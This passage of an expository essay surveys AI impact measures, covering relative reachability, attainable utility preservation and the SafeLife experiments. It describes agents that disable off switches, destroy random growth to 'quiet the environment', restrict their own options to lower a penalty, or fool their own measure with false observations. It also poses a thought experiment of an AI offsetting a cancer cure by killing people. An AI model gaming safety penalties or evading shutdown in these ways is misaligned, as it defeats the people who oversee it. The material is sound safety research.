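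A reversible action scores low because it makes no state permanently unreachable. For example, a lamp has two states, on and off. If γ is 0.99, switching it off makes "on" one step further away, so R is (1 − 0.99)/2, or 0.005. A vase also has two states, but breaking it makes "whole" permanently unreachable, so R is 0.5, a hundred times as much. If γ is 1, R is 0 for switching off the lamp.

However, the measure grows more slowly than the damage. In a room of many vases, each breakage halves the number of states still within reach, so breaking k of them gives R = 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The first vase adds 0.5 to R and the tenth adds less than 0.001. If an agent had to break ten eggs for an omelette, smashing a vase afterwards would add only about 0.0005, which is a milder form of the fault in unreachability. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with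 weights learned from human feedback, could partly correct this.

### Effects that arrive late

Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, so the agent gets no penalty for the drop. By the time the vase hits the pavement, doing nothing for one step would not have saved it, so the baseline contains a broken vase too, and the agent gets no penalty then either.

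The remedy is an *inaction rollout*. The agent simulates doing nothing from its current state and from the baseline state, then compares the two futures. In one, the vase falls and breaks, and in the other, it is still in the agent's hand. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average over all later moments. If a vase will break two steps from now and the rollout discount is 0.9, the penalty is 0.9² × 0.5, or 0.405, compared with 0.5 for breaking it immediately.

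### The gridworld results

Krakovna and colleagues ran every combination of baseline and measure with a simple learning agent, averaging over 20 runs. Besides the sushi and the vase, they used a world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner for good, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable. These are the results for the discounted versions of two measures:

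| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | unreachability | leaves it | keeps it safe | corner |
| Starting state | relative reachability | takes it | keeps it safe | movable |
| Inaction since the start | unreachability | leaves it | puts it back | corner |
| Inaction since the start | relative reachability | leaves it | puts it back | movable |
| Stepwise inaction | unreachability | leaves it | keeps it safe | corner |
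| Stepwise inaction | relative reachability | leaves it | keeps it safe | movable |

Attainable utility, which compares how well the agent could pursue a set of goals, gave much the same results as relative reachability. Unreachability passes the sushi test with the starting state baseline, but *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the experiments, says this is "arguably, for the wrong reason". The agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choices.

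The offsetting in the vase column comes from a very small penalty. Suppose the agent would need three steps to break the rescued vase. The state "broken" is then slightly harder to reach than in the baseline, where the vase is already broken, and the penalty R is (1 − 0.99³)/2, or about 0.015 per step. This is enough to make the agent put the vase back, because it loses no reward by doing so. With γ at 1 the penalty disappears, and the agent leaves the vase alone even with inaction since the start as the baseline. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, the penalty comes back, because a whole vase gives the agent more options than a broken one.

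Penalizing gains as well as losses helps in another test, where the agent can disable an off switch that would end the episode before it reaches its goal. When the baseline was inaction since the start of the episode, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those also penalized for gains did not. But a penalty on gains discourages improvements that people would welcome.

The failures in these experiments are stronger evidence than the successes. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight values of the weight μ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a performance score hidden from the agent. A penalty that failed therefore failed even at the best weight tried. A designer outside the laboratory has no such score for choosing μ, and these agents also had a perfect simulator of what would happen if they did nothing.

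### When undoing is the right thing to do

The 2019 version of the paper favoured stepwise inaction, but its lead author had changed her mind a year later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to go to the shop. It opens the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase breaks by default, so closing the door does not cancel the penalty.

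*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives a more alarming case. An agent driving a car accelerates along a straight road towards a red light and a pedestrian. It is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. At the light, doing nothing means driving on, so hitting the pedestrian adds no penalty, though braking might add one.

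Closing the door and braking are both forms of offsetting. Stepwise inaction removes the incentive for all offsetting, good and bad. The 2020 paper therefore recommends comparing with inaction since the start, and relies on the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. If the agent gets 1 point for every step on which the vase is whole, instead of 50 points for the rescue, it gives up future reward by putting the vase back on the belt. At a penalty of 0.015 per step, the agent would gain from offsetting only if μ were above about 67.

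Krakovna told AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that the reward in the original vase world had another design flaw. In her first version, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back, collecting the reward each time. She stopped this by making the vase move ahead of the agent once it was put back, so the agent could never catch it.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to relying on the task reward. A reward for staying in a finished state that is high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore that state's side effects. Many tasks have no finished state. An agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to resist being switched off.

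### The cure for cancer and the cancelled drop in deaths

Offsetting is far more serious when the task matters more. Suppose an AI has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible, and its penalty includes changes in the number of deaths worldwide. The baseline is a world where the AI has done nothing since the start, so people there go on dying of cancer. Each life the cure saves counts as a deviation from that baseline. After delivering the cure and collecting its reward, the AI could remove the deviation by killing as many people as the cure saves.

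Stepwise inaction would prevent this, because the lower death rate becomes the default once the cure is out. It would also remove any incentive to clean up a toxic by-product that had started leaking from the AI's laboratory. A baseline of inaction since the start preserves that incentive, but the task reward then has to protect every benefit of the cure, including whatever people do with their extra years. When AXRP's host raised this difficulty, Krakovna replied that she was not sure it could be done and had no good answer. She mentioned the possibility of restarting the baseline whenever the agent completes its task. That would protect the survivors, but it would also make any mess left at that point part of the default.

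Lindner and colleagues propose drawing a causal graph and forbidding the agent to undo anything downstream of the goal. The rule would stop the AI from undoing the longer lives, which result from the cure, but let it undo the leak, which results from how it made the cure. This requires a correct causal graph and a task with a definite goal. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise based on time. A robot should close the door on its way out, but reversing a change made years ago may do great harm, because other people have since planned around it. An agent that compares whole plans over a limited period would offset its effects within that period and leave older changes alone, though for the cure the period would have to be short.

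### Chance, and other things to compare with

Krakovna and colleagues also formally defined interference in 2020. An agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy would score better than the baseline policy when the task reward is removed and only the term that discourages side effects remains. Their method rewards the agent for remaining able to complete a randomly chosen later task, but only if an imaginary agent that had followed the baseline could complete it too. In worlds without chance, it creates the same incentives as relative reachability, and they proved that it never rewards interference.

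The proof does not extend to environments with randomness. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of days. If the baseline is an average of all days, the vase in it is 90% whole. On a day when the visitor does break it, the agent is penalized for most of the loss, so it has a reason to stop the visitor. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare with what would have happened on that particular day, but this requires a simulator. Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of forecasts avoids the problem, because an agent that does nothing leaves the forecast unchanged, whatever the visitor then does. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working penalty that compares forecasts in this way.

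In tests, an exact version of the 2020 method avoided both interference and side effects. A version using a small neural network could handle larger worlds but did less well. In the hardest world, where the agent was supposed to leave three boxes movable, the exact version ran out of memory. The neural network version caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the method's reward. Exact relative reachability also scales poorly because it compares every pair of states. Twenty vases give about a million states and a trillion pairs. One alternative is to estimate reversibility from the order in which events usually occur. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions this approach in connection with tool-using agents.

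Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for some jobs. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a self-driving car on a winding road would not be penalized for spilling coffee on the seats, because doing nothing would have caused a crash that spilled it anyway. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm against a reference action that the designer can choose or take from an existing policy. For the car, that could be staying in lane. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another reference, an agent that hands every decision to a human, but uses it to judge performance rather than impact. Stepwise inaction also remains in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) chose it because the agent is penalized only once for each action and never for not acting, though the open door is still a problem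 for this baseline.

### An agent that restricts itself

Impact penalties can also make an agent's plans inconsistent over time, meaning that the agent gains by restricting what it can do later. In Armstrong's example, a robot gets a reward for reaching a blue button eight steps away. Its penalty depends on how its moves change its access to a red button, which is seven steps away and which it gets no reward for pressing. The direct route passes within three steps of the red button, so the robot incurs a penalty as its access improves and again as it worsens.

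Suppose the discount factor is 0.8, the blue button is worth 10 and the red button carries a weight of 1. Adding up the penalties without discounting them, as Armstrong does, the direct walk earns 1.68 and costs 0.60, a net 1.07. Now let the robot block itself from moving south, towards the red button, for the next 31 turns. It pays 0.21 once for the lost access, then walks past without further penalty and nets 1.47. It never intended to go south and gives up the option purely to lower its penalty. (With a discount factor above about 0.9, the single payment is larger than the saving and the trick stops working.)

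The other two baselines allow similar tricks. Stuart Armstrong (2020) traced the cause to the deviation measure in a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* Attainable utility depends on the best the agent could do with the actions available to it, so changing which actions are available changes the penalty. The same is true of relative reachability. A penalty on the state of the world alone would mostly avoid this, but not entirely, because a robot that disables its own wheels also changes the state of the world.

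Measuring the agent's options also limits what the penalty can detect. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that such methods protect only the agent's own futures. In a comment under Vika's post, Alex Turner gives the example of a vase on the other side of the planet, which an agent could break without losing any option it would have used. An agent can also lose options without visibly changing anything. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests language-model agents in worlds where reading a piece of information can rule out a change the agent needs to make later.

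If the agent can only assign probabilities to the election result, relative reachability with rollouts would give eating apricots for breakfast on election day a tiny penalty, because it lowers by only 0.00004 the chance that a world with Bob in office stays reachable. If the agent's model predicts the result exactly, as the gridworld simulator could, eating the apricots rules out every state with Bob in office and gets about as large a penalty as breaking a vase.

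## One paperclip, a planet of paperclips and the choice of a unit

Relative reachability counts every state that an action puts out of reach, whether or not anyone would want to reach it. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Alex Turner proposed counting goals instead. He started from the idea that a bad impact is a decrease in people's ability to achieve their goals. Impact in general, good or bad, is then any change in the ability to achieve goals.

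An AI that makes one paperclip uses a little wire and energy, and can still do almost anything else afterwards. An AI that turns the planet into paperclips has used up what every other goal would need. A measure of physical change would also rank the second as the larger impact, but it could miss a gain in power. For example, an AI that writes itself a much better general-purpose planning algorithm may move almost nothing, yet it can now achieve nearly any goal more easily. Turner counts this as a large impact too. Improving an algorithm that only bends wire has a small impact, because it helps with little else.

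This definition also ignores a moving hand's pull on the moon, which leaves every goal about as achievable as before.

People's ability to achieve their goals is hard to compute, so Turner uses the agent's own ability as a stand-in. The agent then doesn't need to know what people want. The stand-in works best when the agent and people depend on the same floor, tools and fuel. It fails for things the agent has no use for, such as the vase on the other side of the planet.

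### The penalty with three goals

Turner called the method *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. Turner and colleagues give its simplest form, in which the designer supplies a list of auxiliary goals that the agent uses only to measure impact. For each goal i, the attainable utility is Qᵢ(s, a), the Q-value of action a in state s. The null action is written ∅.

**R = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)**

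The first sum adds up how much the action changes each attainable utility, compared with doing nothing. The second, a scaling term, adds up the utilities the agent could attain after doing nothing. If the designer doubles all the auxiliary rewards, both sums double and R stays the same.

Suppose a workshop robot's task is to make paperclips, and its auxiliary goals are cleaning the floor, stacking pallets and delivering parcels. If it does nothing, it could score 10 on each auxiliary goal, so the scaling term is 30. It can take one of three actions, and μ is 2. All the numbers are invented.

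| Action | Clean | Stack | Deliver | Total change | R | u | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make one paperclip | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Use up all the metal and fuel | 2 | 4 | 6 | 18 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Take control of every other robot | 19 | 18 | 17 | 24 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

With the penalty, the robot makes one paperclip. Without it, the robot would take control of the other robots. It would also do so if the penalty counted only losses, because taking control improves its prospects on all three goals. The absolute values also stop gains from cancelling losses. If the robot traded its cleaning equipment for a forklift, it might lose 8 points on cleaning and gain 8 on stacking, and a plain sum of the changes would be zero.

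A weakness of the scaling term is that adding a constant to an auxiliary reward raises every Q-value without changing the best way to pursue that goal. If each number in the three goal columns were 10 higher, the total changes would stay the same, but the scaling term would rise to 60. R would halve, and the robot would use up all the metal and fuel, for a U of 0.3. Turner and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids this problem, dividing by the penalty for some mild action. The 2018 version had already done this, using the penalty for making one paperclip.

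### A paperclip as the unit

In that version, the designer builds a device that makes one paperclip whenever it receives a signal. At each step the agent estimates how much sending the signal would change its attainable utilities. That estimate is the unit of impact, and the designer gives the agent a budget of N units. When an action's impact R is measured in these units, μ is 1/N.

In the workshop the unit is 0.3. Using up the metal and fuel has an impact of 18/0.3, or 60 paperclips, and taking control of the robots has an impact of 80. With a budget N of 20, the penalties for these are 3 and 4 points of utility. The task can never be worth more than 1, so the agent rejects both. The penalty for making one paperclip is 0.05, so that is still worthwhile. If N were 100, the penalty for using up the metal and fuel would be only 0.6 and the agent would choose to do it, so the safety of the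 scheme depends heavily on N. Turner advises starting with a small N and raising it slowly.

A fixed reference action is useful because nobody knows in advance whether a change of 0.3 in attainable utility is large or small. The figure depends on the goals, how far ahead the agent looks and what it could already do. The change caused by the reference action, which serves as the unit, depends on the same things, so the ratio of the two changes should be more stable than either change alone.

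The device's impact may occasionally be large, however. Suppose the workshop is down to its last reel of wire, so making one paperclip would spoil many other plans, and the reading rises from 0.3 to 6. A budget of 20 units would then cover a total change of 120. If taking control of the other robots still changed the total by 24, the penalty would be only 0.2, and the agent would do it. An agent might even use up the wire on purpose to get a larger budget. The unit is meant to be *at most* the impact of a paperclip, so Turner keeps the smallest non-zero reading so far and gives a penalty of 1.01, more than any task is worth, to any action that the agent expects to raise the unit. He also suggests taking the smallest non-zero reading from 50 similar devices. A reading of zero would make the agent divide by zero, so every action except doing nothing then gets the 1.01 penalty.

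Keeping the minimum makes errors in the other direction permanent. If the agent once becomes 99% sure that someone is about to shut it down, everything it expects to attain shrinks a hundredfold, and the reading could fall to 0.003. If the shutdown didn't happen, the low reading would remain. The budget would then be 0.06 and an ordinary paperclip would use 5, so the agent would do nothing from then on.

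Turner also had to make the agent count its past penalties. Suppose pressing a button usually finishes a task, with a small impact. If the button failed, an agent that counts only future penalties could keep pressing it forever, because each new plan would carry only a small penalty. Turner therefore adds the past penalties to any plan that involves further action, but not to the plan of doing nothing. The total resets to zero after a long period, for which he suggests a century.

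### What the theorems guarantee

Turner proves that the agent never takes an action whose impact exceeds the whole budget. This is the 1/μ limit that comes from capping u, with μ set to 1/N. Another result rules out one kind of offsetting, because penalties are absolute values and so no later action can lower the total.

The theorem about shutdown is more surprising. An agent that is switched off can achieve nothing, so avoiding a shutdown greatly increases what it can achieve on almost every goal. In Turner's example, an agent believes there is a 95% chance that a person will switch it off. Its three equally weighted goals, each worth 1, are to stand in the left, middle or right square. If it disables the switch, each attainable utility rises by 0.95 on average. With a unit of 0.5, the penalty is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, which exceeds the budget of one unit, so the agent leaves the switch alone.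 It has no reason to switch itself off either, and doing so would carry a penalty of 0.1 because there is a 5% chance it would have stayed on.

The theorem Turner calls "no free attainable utility" shows that if an action changes how well the agent can do at its own task, it must also change how well the agent could do at some other goal. An agent therefore can't make progress without incurring some penalty. The proof assumes that the auxiliary goals include every utility function a computer could calculate, with simpler ones weighted more heavily, which no real agent could manage.

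Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed how the result can fail for a smaller set of auxiliary goals. Suppose the goals differ only in how much they value intact vases relative to intact flowerpots, and all score zero once everything is broken. If the agent starts in a room where everything is broken beyond repair, no action incurs a penalty. Turner agreed, but expected many finite sets to work in practice because resources and power help with most goals. Shah also read the theorem as proof that the penalty favours inaction, not that it measures impact. That seems right, since a penalty can be above zero for every useful action and still be badly out of proportion to the harm.

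The budget theorem has a similar limit. It applies to impact as the agent calculates it, and Turner listed several ways the agent could keep that figure low. It could delay an effect until after the period it counts. It could also build a device that feeds it false observations, so that its attainable utilities appear unchanged while it pursues its task without restraint. Turner proposed penalizing any step that doesn't bring the task closer, on the grounds that such steps serve only to avoid the penalty. He left open how to apply this to large actions such as "go to the shop and buy food", which can hide many smaller steps.

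### A penalty that permits nothing

Turner had listed properties that an impact measure should have. It should work for any task, in any environment and with any way of describing the world, and it should not depend on human values. It should penalize larger and less reversible effects more heavily and rest on one natural concept, and the agent should accept correction. Turner judged that AUP provably had some of these properties and probably had the rest.

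Shah replied that a much cruder penalty, 1.01 for every action and 0 for doing nothing, does almost as well. An agent with this penalty is perfectly safe because it never does anything. Shah counted the penalty as meeting every criterion on Turner's list except the one requiring a natural concept. Turner pointed to that exception, and Shah answered that "anything other than doing nothing has an impact" is arguably a natural idea too. The list needed a requirement that the AI be able to do something useful. Turner said he was thinking of adding one, and he later withdrew the list as a way of grading impact measures.

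Given this objection, the checklist is no longer evidence for AUP. But unlike the constant penalty, AUP gives the single paperclip a far smaller penalty than the takeover, so the objection doesn't show that AUP has the same fault.

Shah's second objection applies to AUP directly. People know and accept the paperclip device, but almost anything else the agent does might make them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. In the workshop, each percentage point added to the chance of shutdown lowers each attainable utility by 0.1, for a total penalty of 0.3, as much as making one paperclip. If the agent tidied a shelf in an unfamiliar way and this worried the staff enough to raise the chance by 20 points, it would use up the whole budget of 20. Turner accepted that this might happen but was undecided about whether it was a fault. It also gives the agent a reason to prefer actions that people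 approve of, which he saw as an advantage.

Turner conceded more on the details. Shah estimated that the rule against raising the unit would by default exclude about half of all actions, since about half would be expected to raise it slightly. Turner called this "a great point". Shah also thought that taking the minimum of 50 readings made the agent much more likely to be paralysed. Turner replied that he had concentrated on preventing bad outcomes and expected the rules to be easy to relax.

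More broadly, Shah doubted that any impact measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the AI able to do useful work. If people had cared enormously about being better than machines at Go, then the program that beat the best human players, AlphaGo, would have been a catastrophe despite having very little physical effect. A measure independent of human values would have to assign AlphaGo the same impact in that world as in this one.

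Turner answered that a single defeat wouldn't permanently ruin any goal people have, since they can switch the program off and go on playing. Real catastrophes, in his view, destroy the ability to achieve many different goals, and an agent that causes only recoverable harm has met the standard. This is a good answer to the Go example, but it also lowers the impact assigned to some smaller harms. Turner accepted that breaking a vase has much less impact where the agent could buy another one than in a gridworld with no shops.

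Turner's answer about usefulness is less convincing. He remarked that nobody had yet named a goal AUP could not pursue at low impact, and Shah suggested designing a robot to care for elderly people. A good design would change what many people can do and might also help somebody build a dangerous AI, so the penalty would either block the design or allow the danger. Turner's main reply was that the agent's concern about being switched off gives it some awareness of what people want. But as Shah pointed out, the more AUP relies on people's approval to separate good designs from bad ones, the more it depends on human values.

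Another commenter doubted that the size of an agent's impact was the right thing to limit. People may want AI to help them negotiate agreements, manage new technologies and improve institutions in a fast-changing world. Doing that work well has large effects, and doing it badly may not have larger ones. Turner replied that a budget would at least limit how far any single agent could push the world in one direction.

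Shah acknowledged that he had not proved his broader claim. Turner, who had worked on AUP for about two months, could fairly object that people had wrongly called earlier problems with impact measures impossible, and he did not present AUP as safe for very capable AI. But the doubts about usefulness lasted. His list of *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* (Turner, 2019) included the possibility that low-impact agents are much harder to put to useful work, and the pressure on companies to skip safety measures that take time and computing power. Krakovna told AXRP (2021) that she largely agreed with Shah that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of values.

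### Five small worlds

The early experiments show that AUP does not always paralyse an agent. Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square in four of them and for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt in the fifth. A hidden score deducted 2 points for the side effect each world was designed to test. The main AUP agent had a perfect model of its world, planned nine steps ahead and compared each action with stepwise inaction. A second version learned by trial and error and compared only one step at a time.

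| What the agent should avoid | AUP, planning | AUP, one step | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Bumping into a person | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Disabling its off switch | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Putting the rescued vase back on the belt | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | pass | pass | pass | pass |

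The comparison with relative reachability favours AUP less than it appears to, because relative reachability was tested with a different baseline, inaction since the start, and counted only losses of reachability. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also counted gains.

The one-step version failed the off-switch test because the agent had two steps in which to disable the switch. If it did nothing at the first step, it could still disable the switch at the second, so its attainable utilities hardly fell. For a goal of staying on, with the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1. Comparing staying on with being shut down would give a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250.

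In each trial, the researchers drew 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every possible state of the world a random value between 0 and 1. None was specifically about crates or people, but the agent still avoided the side effects, even with only five goals. Turner and colleagues concluded that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. This is plausible in a small grid, because a random goal gives some value to every position of the crate, and losing half the positions is likely to hurt most goals. The researchers suggested that an agent with a limited view of its surroundings would need a few goals related to its work. Later experiments in SafeLife, a much larger game world, required another way to choose the goals.

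Reaching the goal square ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The formula therefore gave finishing the job an R of 1, as if the agent had destroyed all its options. With the penalty weight μ at its default of 0.67, the agent kept 0.33 of its point and finished, but it never finished when μ was above 1. The one-step version left its off switch alone only when μ was above 1, so no single weight made it both safe in the off-switch world and useful in the others. This is a small example of Shah's conflict, which the planning version avoided.

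That version required a perfect model, and every version requires a measure of how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal. Overman and Bayati keep the sum of absolute differences but replace the Q-values with scores from any evaluators the designer has, including smaller language models.

If AUP's auxiliary goals were cleaning, stacking and delivering, the election breakfast would carry almost no penalty, even if the agent knew that the man's vote was decisive. The agent could do those tasks about equally well under Alice or Bob. But if one of the goals were to have Bob in office, or if Alice planned to switch the agent off, serving apricots would carry a large penalty if the agent knew about the tie and a tiny one if it didn't.

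## SafeLife and telling the agent's effects from ordinary change

AUP passed its early tests in small, predictable gridworlds. Anything that moved without the agent's help, like the pallet on its way to a person, followed a fixed schedule, so the designers could work out exactly what the agent had changed. In the real world, weather, traffic and other people don't follow fixed schedules. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a test world in which parts of the board keep changing at random whether or not the agent acts.

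### Fragile patterns and restless ones

SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and every other cell stays as it is. Some patterns never change. A two-by-two block, for example, is stable because each of its cells has three living neighbours, but one extra living cell beside it can wipe it out within a few steps. Other patterns oscillate or spread chaotically.

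SafeLife adds an agent that walks around the board and can create or destroy a living cell next to it. In some levels it earns three points for each cell of the patterns it builds on blue squares, and in others it earns one point for each red cell it clears away. It gets one more point for reaching the exit. The board also contains green patterns, and disturbing them doesn't affect the score. They correspond to the vase in earlier examples, and the test is whether the agent leaves them alone without being told to.

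Some levels also have spawners, which keep creating yellow cells at random. Yellow growth soon comes back after the agent walks through it, but a broken green pattern stays broken. A good measure of side effects should therefore count damage to the green patterns and largely ignore damage to the yellow growth.

### Scoring by what usually happens

Wainwright and Eckersley compare averages over many steps rather than one final board with one untouched board, because the yellow cells would be in different places even if the agent had done nothing. When the agent finishes, they run the board for another 1,000 steps without it and record how much of that time each square holds a living cell of a given colour. They then run a fresh copy of the starting board without the agent for as long as the agent's episode lasted, and record the next 1,000 steps in the same way.

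The score is based on the *earth-mover distance* between the two records, which is the smallest total change needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell by d squares counts as tanh(d/5), which is about 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five, and approaches 1 for long moves. Adding or removing a cell counts as 1. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021) work through a board with seven green cells, four of which die after the agent puts a living cell beside them. The distance is 4, and dividing it by the seven cells that would have survived gives a score of 4/7, or about 0.57. The score can exceed 1 if the agent makes the green cells multiply.

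Averaging over time makes the score insensitive to changes that don't last. A "blinker" is a row of three cells that switches between horizontal and vertical at every step. If an agent delayed it by one step, every later board would differ from the board without the delay, but each square would still be alive for the same share of the time, so the score would be 0. This method is similar to Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities with and without the AI, except that the testers measure frequencies in a simulator afterwards instead of forecasting them.

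On a board with spawners, two untouched runs don't match exactly. With 1,000 samples, they differ by about 0.1, or 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. For example, a square that is alive a tenth of the time would be alive in about 100 of 1,000 independent snapshots, give or take nine or ten, and two such counts typically differ by about 11. The difference shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. An agent that touches nothing therefore gets a yellow score of about 0.1 with 1,000 samples. On a board without randomness, the two runs are identical and it scores exactly 0.

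Each record comes from a single run, which works as long as one long run visits much the same states as many separate runs would. The method could fail if a random burst of yellow destroyed a green pattern in one run but left it intact in the other, because the agent's score would then include damage it hadn't caused. Wainwright and Eckersley fenced in the spawners in the levels used to score agents, which makes such accidents less likely.

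The SafeLife paper also insists that designers use the side-effect score only to test agents, never to train them. An agent trained on the score would learn to protect green cells specifically, so the experiment would show nothing about side effects that nobody had listed.

### The penalty that made an agent more destructive

Wainwright and Eckersley trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. Some had no impact penalty. Others had a simple one based on the starting state, which took away μ points whenever a square changed from its original condition and gave them back if the square returned to it. The penalty ignored the goal squares and the agent's own position. The results for the task of clearing red cells, averaged over 100 levels, were:

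| Spawners? | μ | Share of task done | Steps taken | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0 | 0.76 | 69 | 0.27 | – |
| no | 1.0 | 0.70 | 153 | 0.19 | – |
| no | 2.0 | 0.53 | 562 | 0.10 | – |
| yes | 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| yes | 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| yes | 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| yes | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On the still boards, the penalty made the agent somewhat safer but somewhat reduced its performance. On boards with spawners, a penalty of 0.5 raised the yellow score from 0.09, which is indistinguishable from no interference, to 0.91, meaning the agent had destroyed nearly all the random growth.

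The starting board had no growth around the spawners, so every new yellow cell counted as a deviation. Suppose the growth settles at about 20 living cells. With μ at 0.5, the agent's score stays 10 points lower for as long as they remain. Each cell it removes restores half a point, so clearing two yellow cells earns as much as clearing one red one. The spawner soon replaces them, but if the agent destroys the spawner, it loses only half a point for changing that square and can then clear the growth for good. Weights & Biases, a company that hosts a SafeLife benchmark, warns on its page about the game that an agent may do this "in order to quiet the environment". This is the same interference as in the sushi example, except that the agent now has something new to stop at almost every step.

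The penalty also discouraged the agent from finishing levels. During training, the agent started a new level whenever it reached the exit, and each new level began with a burst of growth that triggered a burst of penalties. This helps explain why the episodes with spawners lasted almost to the 1,000-step limit. The scores in the last row look so safe because the agent did practically nothing at a μ of 1.5.

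The pattern was weaker when the task was to build, perhaps because agents trained to build had less practice at destroying things. The yellow score stayed near 0.1 until μ reached 1.5, when it rose to 0.27 and the agent completed only 3% of the task. In a third kind of level, where the agent only had to find the exit, even a penalty of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to green patterns.

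### One auxiliary goal, learned from pictures

Wainwright and Eckersley suggested AUP as a better penalty but thought it needed more research before it could work on boards this large. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the 2019 gridworlds. An agent will never see most of them, so it can't learn to pursue 30 goals that assign random values to them.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, replaced the 30 goals with one. The agent first took 100,000 random steps and saved what it saw. A neural network called an autoencoder then learned to compress each picture of the board into a single number and roughly reconstruct the picture from it. That number became the auxiliary reward, although it had no particular meaning to a person and nobody chose it to protect green cells.

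The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this goal. It then trained on the real task with the AUP penalty for the last 3.9 million steps. The researchers raised μ slowly from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty before it has learned the task may learn to do nothing.

This penalty suits a board that changes on its own because random growth happens whether or not the agent acts, so it affects the Q-values of acting and of doing nothing alike. The penalty is also small for actions the agent can easily undo. With an auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 and the experiments' discount factor of 0.97, attainable utility differs by at most 1 between two states that the agent can move between in one step, but by as much as 33 if there is no way back. Pushing a crate aside therefore adds little penalty as long as the agent can push it back, whereas the starting-state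 penalty applies in full until the agent does so.

The comparison agents included PPO without a penalty, PPO with roughly the 2019 starting-state penalty, and a different learning method called DQN, also without a penalty. A fourth used AUP with a cruder auxiliary goal, a random weighted sum of the squares in a blurred picture. All figures in this table are relative to PPO without a penalty:

| Task | AUP, side effects | AUP, reward | Starting-state penalty |
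|---|---|---|---|
| Build, few green patterns | 28% | higher | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Clear red cells | about 75% | about equal | far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build, many green patterns | 63% | lower | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build, with spawners | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

The starting-state penalty scores well on the three still boards partly because of how the experiment was set up. The hidden score measures change to green cells, and on a still board an untouched green cell stays as it was at the start, so the penalty trains the agent on nearly the same measure used to test it. In the task with spawners, the agent trained with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. AUP had its best overall result in that task, where even the cruder auxiliary goal cut side effects by 48%, though it helped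 little in the others.

Surprisingly, AUP earned more reward than PPO in two of the tasks. Adding a penalty could not help an agent that already maximized task reward perfectly, so PPO must have been playing below its best. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty provided a useful training signal. AUP may also have been safer partly because it finished sooner. With spawners, its episodes were 67% as long as PPO's, which left less time to do damage, but it also did only about 58% as much damage per step.

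Other results are harder to explain. Using four or eight auxiliary goals made side effects worse, although more goals had helped in the gridworlds. In a further set of runs on the first building task, AUP caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 28% as many, and earned 98% of PPO's reward. In a blog post also titled *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner listed as open questions why results varied between sets of levels and why AUP did better on the board with spawners than on the seemingly easier task of clearing red cells. The method had needed less engineering than he expected, but he was still "somewhat pessimistic" about using impact penalties directly on artificial general intelligence.

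### From the game to agents in the world

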